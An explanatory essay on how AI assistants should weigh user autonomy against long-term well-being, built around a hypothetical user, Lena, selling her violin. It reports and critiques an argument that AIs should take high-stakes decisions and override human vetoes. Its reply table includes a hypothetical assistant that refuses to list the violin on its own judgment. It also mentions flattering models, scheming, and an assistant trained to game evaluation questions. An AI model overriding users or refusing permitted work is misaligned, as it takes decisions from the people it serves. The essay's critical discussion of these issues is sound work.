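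Koralus wants AI agents to behave more like Socrates, asking questions that help people think and letting them reach their own conclusions. But questions can also steer people. "What did you love about playing?" and "How often have you played in the last five years?" are both fair questions, but they push Lena in opposite directions. Lang doubts that a Socratic AI could be completely neutral, since something has to determine which questions it asks. Lena might also resent being interviewed when she asked for help with an advertisement.

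### Training for long-term well-being

A company could adopt any of these policies and still train an assistant that mainly tells people what they like to hear. Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that this is likely when developers train models on people's ratings of single replies. They cite a study by Luettgau and colleagues in which people readily followed an AI's personal advice but their well-being did not improve, and another study in which flattering models made users more dependent.

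Anderson and colleagues want AI providers to offer at least one opt-in mode trained and tested for long-term well-being. Users would also choose a role for the assistant. A concierge does what they ask, a collaborator thinks a problem through with them, and a coach challenges them. If the assistant disagreed, it would briefly explain why, based on evidence or the user's own goals, and the user could overrule it.

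Suppose someone keeps asking whether a person they are dating is still interested. A comforting answer may be perfectly good the first time, and it would probably get a high rating every time. But after several weeks of comforting answers, the user may be no closer to facing what is going on. Anderson and colleagues describe three ways to train a model to take this into account:

1. The cheapest is to score each reply for features that psychologists link to well-being, such as helping the user live with uncertainty or see the other person's point of view.
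2. A more expensive method is to train a second model to predict from part of a conversation how things will turn out, and reward the assistant for replies that improve the prediction.
3. The most expensive is to follow users up after days or weeks, and train the assistant to prefer whole conversations that led to less regret or more clarity.

The third method comes closest to measuring what matters, but so much else happens in someone's life over several weeks that it is hard to tell which replies helped. All three methods also depend on what counts as a good outcome. Anderson and colleagues deliberately do not commit to one theory of well-being. They mention regret, progress towards goals, relationships and accurate beliefs, among other things, and propose using established questionnaires about life satisfaction.

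Someone still has to decide how much each of these counts. Suppose researchers score people a year after decisions like Lena's. Those who sold their instruments average 7 out of 10 for life satisfaction, 8 for progress towards their goals and 4 for relationships. Those who kept them average 6, 5 and 8. Both groups total 19, so whoever gives one score slightly more weight decides which advice the model learns to give.

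Some of the measures can also mislead by themselves, since persuasion can lower regret and adaptation can raise life satisfaction.

In *Positive Alignment*, Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues (2026), who include researchers from Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and several universities, argue that AI should help people flourish as well as avoid harming them. They compare AI safety research to psychology before it began to study happiness as well as illness. They warn that helping people flourish could become paternalism if a system pushes everyone towards its hidden values, so they argue that users and communities should decide what the system aims at. They distinguish "consented guidance", in which people authorize an AI to help them act on their higher-order goals, from "technocratic imposition", in which someone else sets or enforces those goals.

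This is a good safeguard against a company's idea of the good life, but it means adapted wishes can do harm a second time. Asked what flourishing meant for her, Jayamma might well have left out equal pay. Asking her community might not have helped, since she probably learned there what women could expect. Laukkonen and colleagues could reply that people should be free to revise their goals, but that freedom only helps those who come to see a reason to use it.

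Opt-in modes have a similar weakness, because the people whose wishes have adapted most may be the least likely to ask for a coach. Lena, for example, wants to sell a violin and has no obvious reason to ask for one. Turning the coach on for everyone would reach more of these people, but it would also challenge people who know what they want. Anderson and colleagues admit that even an opt-in design can steer people through its defaults and labels, and they want someone to audit these.

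### Handing the decision to the AI

All these proposals leave the final decision with people, who may ignore good advice. In *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs*, a guest essay for the research organization Forethought, the pseudonymous blogger Bentham's Bulldog (2026) argues that humanity should eventually let AIs make most high-stakes decisions. The essay is about matters such as governments and the use of resources in space, not personal decisions such as selling one's belongings.

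Bentham's Bulldog thinks that AIs could become more virtuous and intelligent than people, and fast enough to make decisions that humans would make too slowly. They should also be willing to change their values in response to moral arguments, because every past society has made serious moral mistakes and ours probably has too. Before anyone hands them power, there should be strong evidence that they aren't scheming, that they are good at philosophy, and that their preferences are stable enough to act on. They should also have done well with lower-stakes decisions, such as running a company.

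One of the main arguments is that consulting wise AIs wouldn't be enough, because the AI will usually be right when it disagrees with a human, so a human veto would make decisions worse. Bentham's Bulldog compares this to letting a beginner veto the chess moves of Magnus Carlsen, one of the best players in history.

The chess comparison works when everyone agrees on what winning is. Carlsen and the beginner both want checkmate, but an AI and a society may disagree about what a good future is, and people would need a way to tell whether the AI was wiser or only different. Bentham's Bulldog replies that people should first test the AIs' philosophical ability. Bentham's Bulldog also argues that we have reason now to pursue what we would pursue after reflecting, just as someone has reason not to drink something they would refuse if they knew it was poisoned. However, Carlsmith's altruist, who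 could become an egoist by reading a novel, shows that reflection isn't always like learning that a drink is poisoned.

Another objection is that people would lose the power to govern themselves, even if the AIs governed well. Bentham's Bulldog answers that voters already hand most decisions to representatives, and that democracy may be valuable because of the decisions it produces. But voters choose their representatives and can remove them. Bentham's Bulldog partly accepts this concern and suggests that an early handover should include a legal process for humans to take back control. Bentham's Bulldog also argues that ignoring the interests of future digital minds could disenfranchise far more beings than a handover would. That may be a good reason to give those minds a say in government, but it doesn't show that humans should lose theirs.

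The essay also proposes a compromise in which humans keep control of the solar system and AIs direct the use of resources further away. Under that compromise, Lena would still make the decision about the violin. Extending the essay's argument to personal decisions would mean denying her sovereignty over them. She might want to make them herself even if an AI would choose better, just as a chess beginner who loses every game might not want Carlsen to move the pieces for her.

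### What developers tell their models

*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which sets out how Anthropic wants its assistant Claude to behave, already covers some of these matters. It asks Claude to respect a user's right to decide things "within their own life and purview". If someone wants a bug fixed in a way Claude disagrees with, Claude can voice its concerns but should then try to do it their way. Claude should also consider people's long-term flourishing without being paternalistic or assuming too much about what they "really" want.

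Askell and colleagues consider reliance on Claude acceptable if it is the kind "that a person would endorse on reflection". Someone who asks for code may not want to learn how to write it, and can then rely on Claude. It is different if they have said they want to improve their skills. If someone relies on Claude for emotional support, Claude can give it while showing that it cares about the person having other support.

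These cases are easy because people would reach the same answer after almost any amount of reflection. It is harder to say what someone would endorse if she has let Claude settle her personal decisions for ten years. She might have been horrified by the idea at the start but now find it very convenient. Carlsmith, one of the constitution's two lead authors, argued in his earlier essay that there is no neutral way to choose between idealized versions of a person. But the reliance test doesn't call for Claude to override anyone, so a wrong guess about what someone would endorse does less damage than it would in a system that acted on the guess. Lena's wish to sell fits more naturally under her right to decide about her own life.

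Businesses that build products with Claude can restrict what it does. Askell and colleagues give the example of an instruction not to discuss emotionally difficult topics even if users ask, and say Claude should simply follow it. An online instrument shop could therefore stop Claude from talking to Lena about her partner, even if that conversation might be useful.

In the *Model Spec* (2025), its rules for its assistant, OpenAI described the assistant as a tool and aimed to maximize users' autonomy as far as was safe and feasible. To avoid paternalism, it made as many instructions as possible into guidelines, which users can override without saying so explicitly. In *sharing the latest model spec*, about an earlier version, OpenAI also said the assistant should give critical feedback when appropriate, so that users can make "their own best decisions".

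OpenAI revised its Model Spec in October 2026. The company's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models now need to understand people's intentions and values to handle situations their instructions don't cover. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), one of the spec's five core values is human agency, which means strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves. Another is care, which includes attending to the circumstances of the people affected. OpenAI also added guidance on using past conversations and memories to understand what people want, which could make Lena's old message relevant.

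OpenAI says the foundation of its approach is "understanding and helping people pursue what matters to them". That could mean what matters to Lena today or what would matter to her after reflection, and these may differ. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, thinks the new version is similar to the old one in philosophy and practice. He complains that many of the new examples have answers too obvious to teach a model what to do in difficult cases.

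### Six replies to Lena

Suppose that Lena has used the assistant for years and once told it that she wanted to see more people. She now asks it to help her sell the violin. Depending on which proposal its developers followed, the assistant might reply in one of these ways:

| Approach | First reply | If Lena still wants to sell |
|---|---|---|
| Role norms (Zhi-Xuan and colleagues) | "An ensemble near you has a paid place. If you'd still like to sell, what price do you have in mind?" | Writes the listing |
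| Co-reasoning (Lang) | "You once wrote that you came home from rehearsal too happy to sleep. What has changed since then?" | Writes the listing, but may not yet conclude that music has stopped mattering to her |
| Socratic agent (Koralus) | "An ensemble near you has a paid place. What would make you glad, in five years, that you had sold?" | Writes the listing |
| Coach (Anderson and colleagues) | "You wanted to see more people, and a local ensemble has a paid place. I'd wait a month, but you can overrule me." | Writes the listing and, if she agrees, later asks whether she regrets selling |
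| Concierge (Anderson and colleagues) | "Who made the violin, and what condition is it in?" | Writes the listing |
| AI with the final say (extending Bentham's Bulldog) | "You'll be better off keeping it, so I won't list it." | Refuses |

Only the last assistant stops the sale. The others differ in how much Lena knows when she decides and how much they ask of her. The concierge doesn't tell her about the ensemble, which is hard to defend when mentioning it would take one sentence. Something close to the first reply would seem to fit Claude's constitution best, since Claude is meant to point out problems it notices and then respect the user's decision.

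Lang's question might help Lena most if she has talked herself out of something she loves. But if her partner is reading over her shoulder, a question about what has changed could start an argument, while news of a paid place probably wouldn't. The coach's advice to wait is based on a reason Lena gave it herself, but it may be wrong if she needs the money to move out. The assistant could therefore begin by mentioning the ensemble, and ask about her old message or her partner only if she seems to want to talk.

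### How to find out which approach serves people better

Researchers could compare these approaches by recruiting people who are bringing a personal decision to an AI and randomly giving each person an assistant that informs them, reasons with them or coaches them. A year later, the researchers would ask whether people endorsed their decisions. If 20% of the people who got only information regretted their choices, and coaching reduced this to 15%, the researchers would need about 900 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

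Even a clear result could mislead, because a persuasive assistant might lower people's regret without improving their choices. To guard against this, before participants received any advice, the researchers could ask them what would count as the decision going well. Once participants had gone a month without the assistant, the researchers would tell them how its developers had trained it to influence them, then ask whether they approved of the decision and of the influence.

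If coaching did better by both people's earlier and later standards, that would be good evidence for it. If it did better only by their later standards, the coach might have changed what people wanted without helping them get what they had wanted before. For example, Lena might have said at the start that playing again would be a success, but be happy without music a year later. Terlazzo's argument suggests that neither answer automatically overrules the other, so the researchers should report both.

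Researchers should also record outcomes that depend less on people's opinions, such as their health, income and how often they see friends. Otherwise they would count it as a success when people were deprived but content. To check whether an assistant had weakened people's judgment, researchers could ask participants to make another decision without it and predict how they would feel about the result.

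The company that sells the assistant shouldn't run the trial or choose whom to follow up. It may earn more when people keep using its product, and it could train the assistant to do well on the questions it knew the researchers would ask. Independent researchers would need to track down the people who stopped using the assistant, since it may have annoyed some of them and helped others so well that they no longer needed it.
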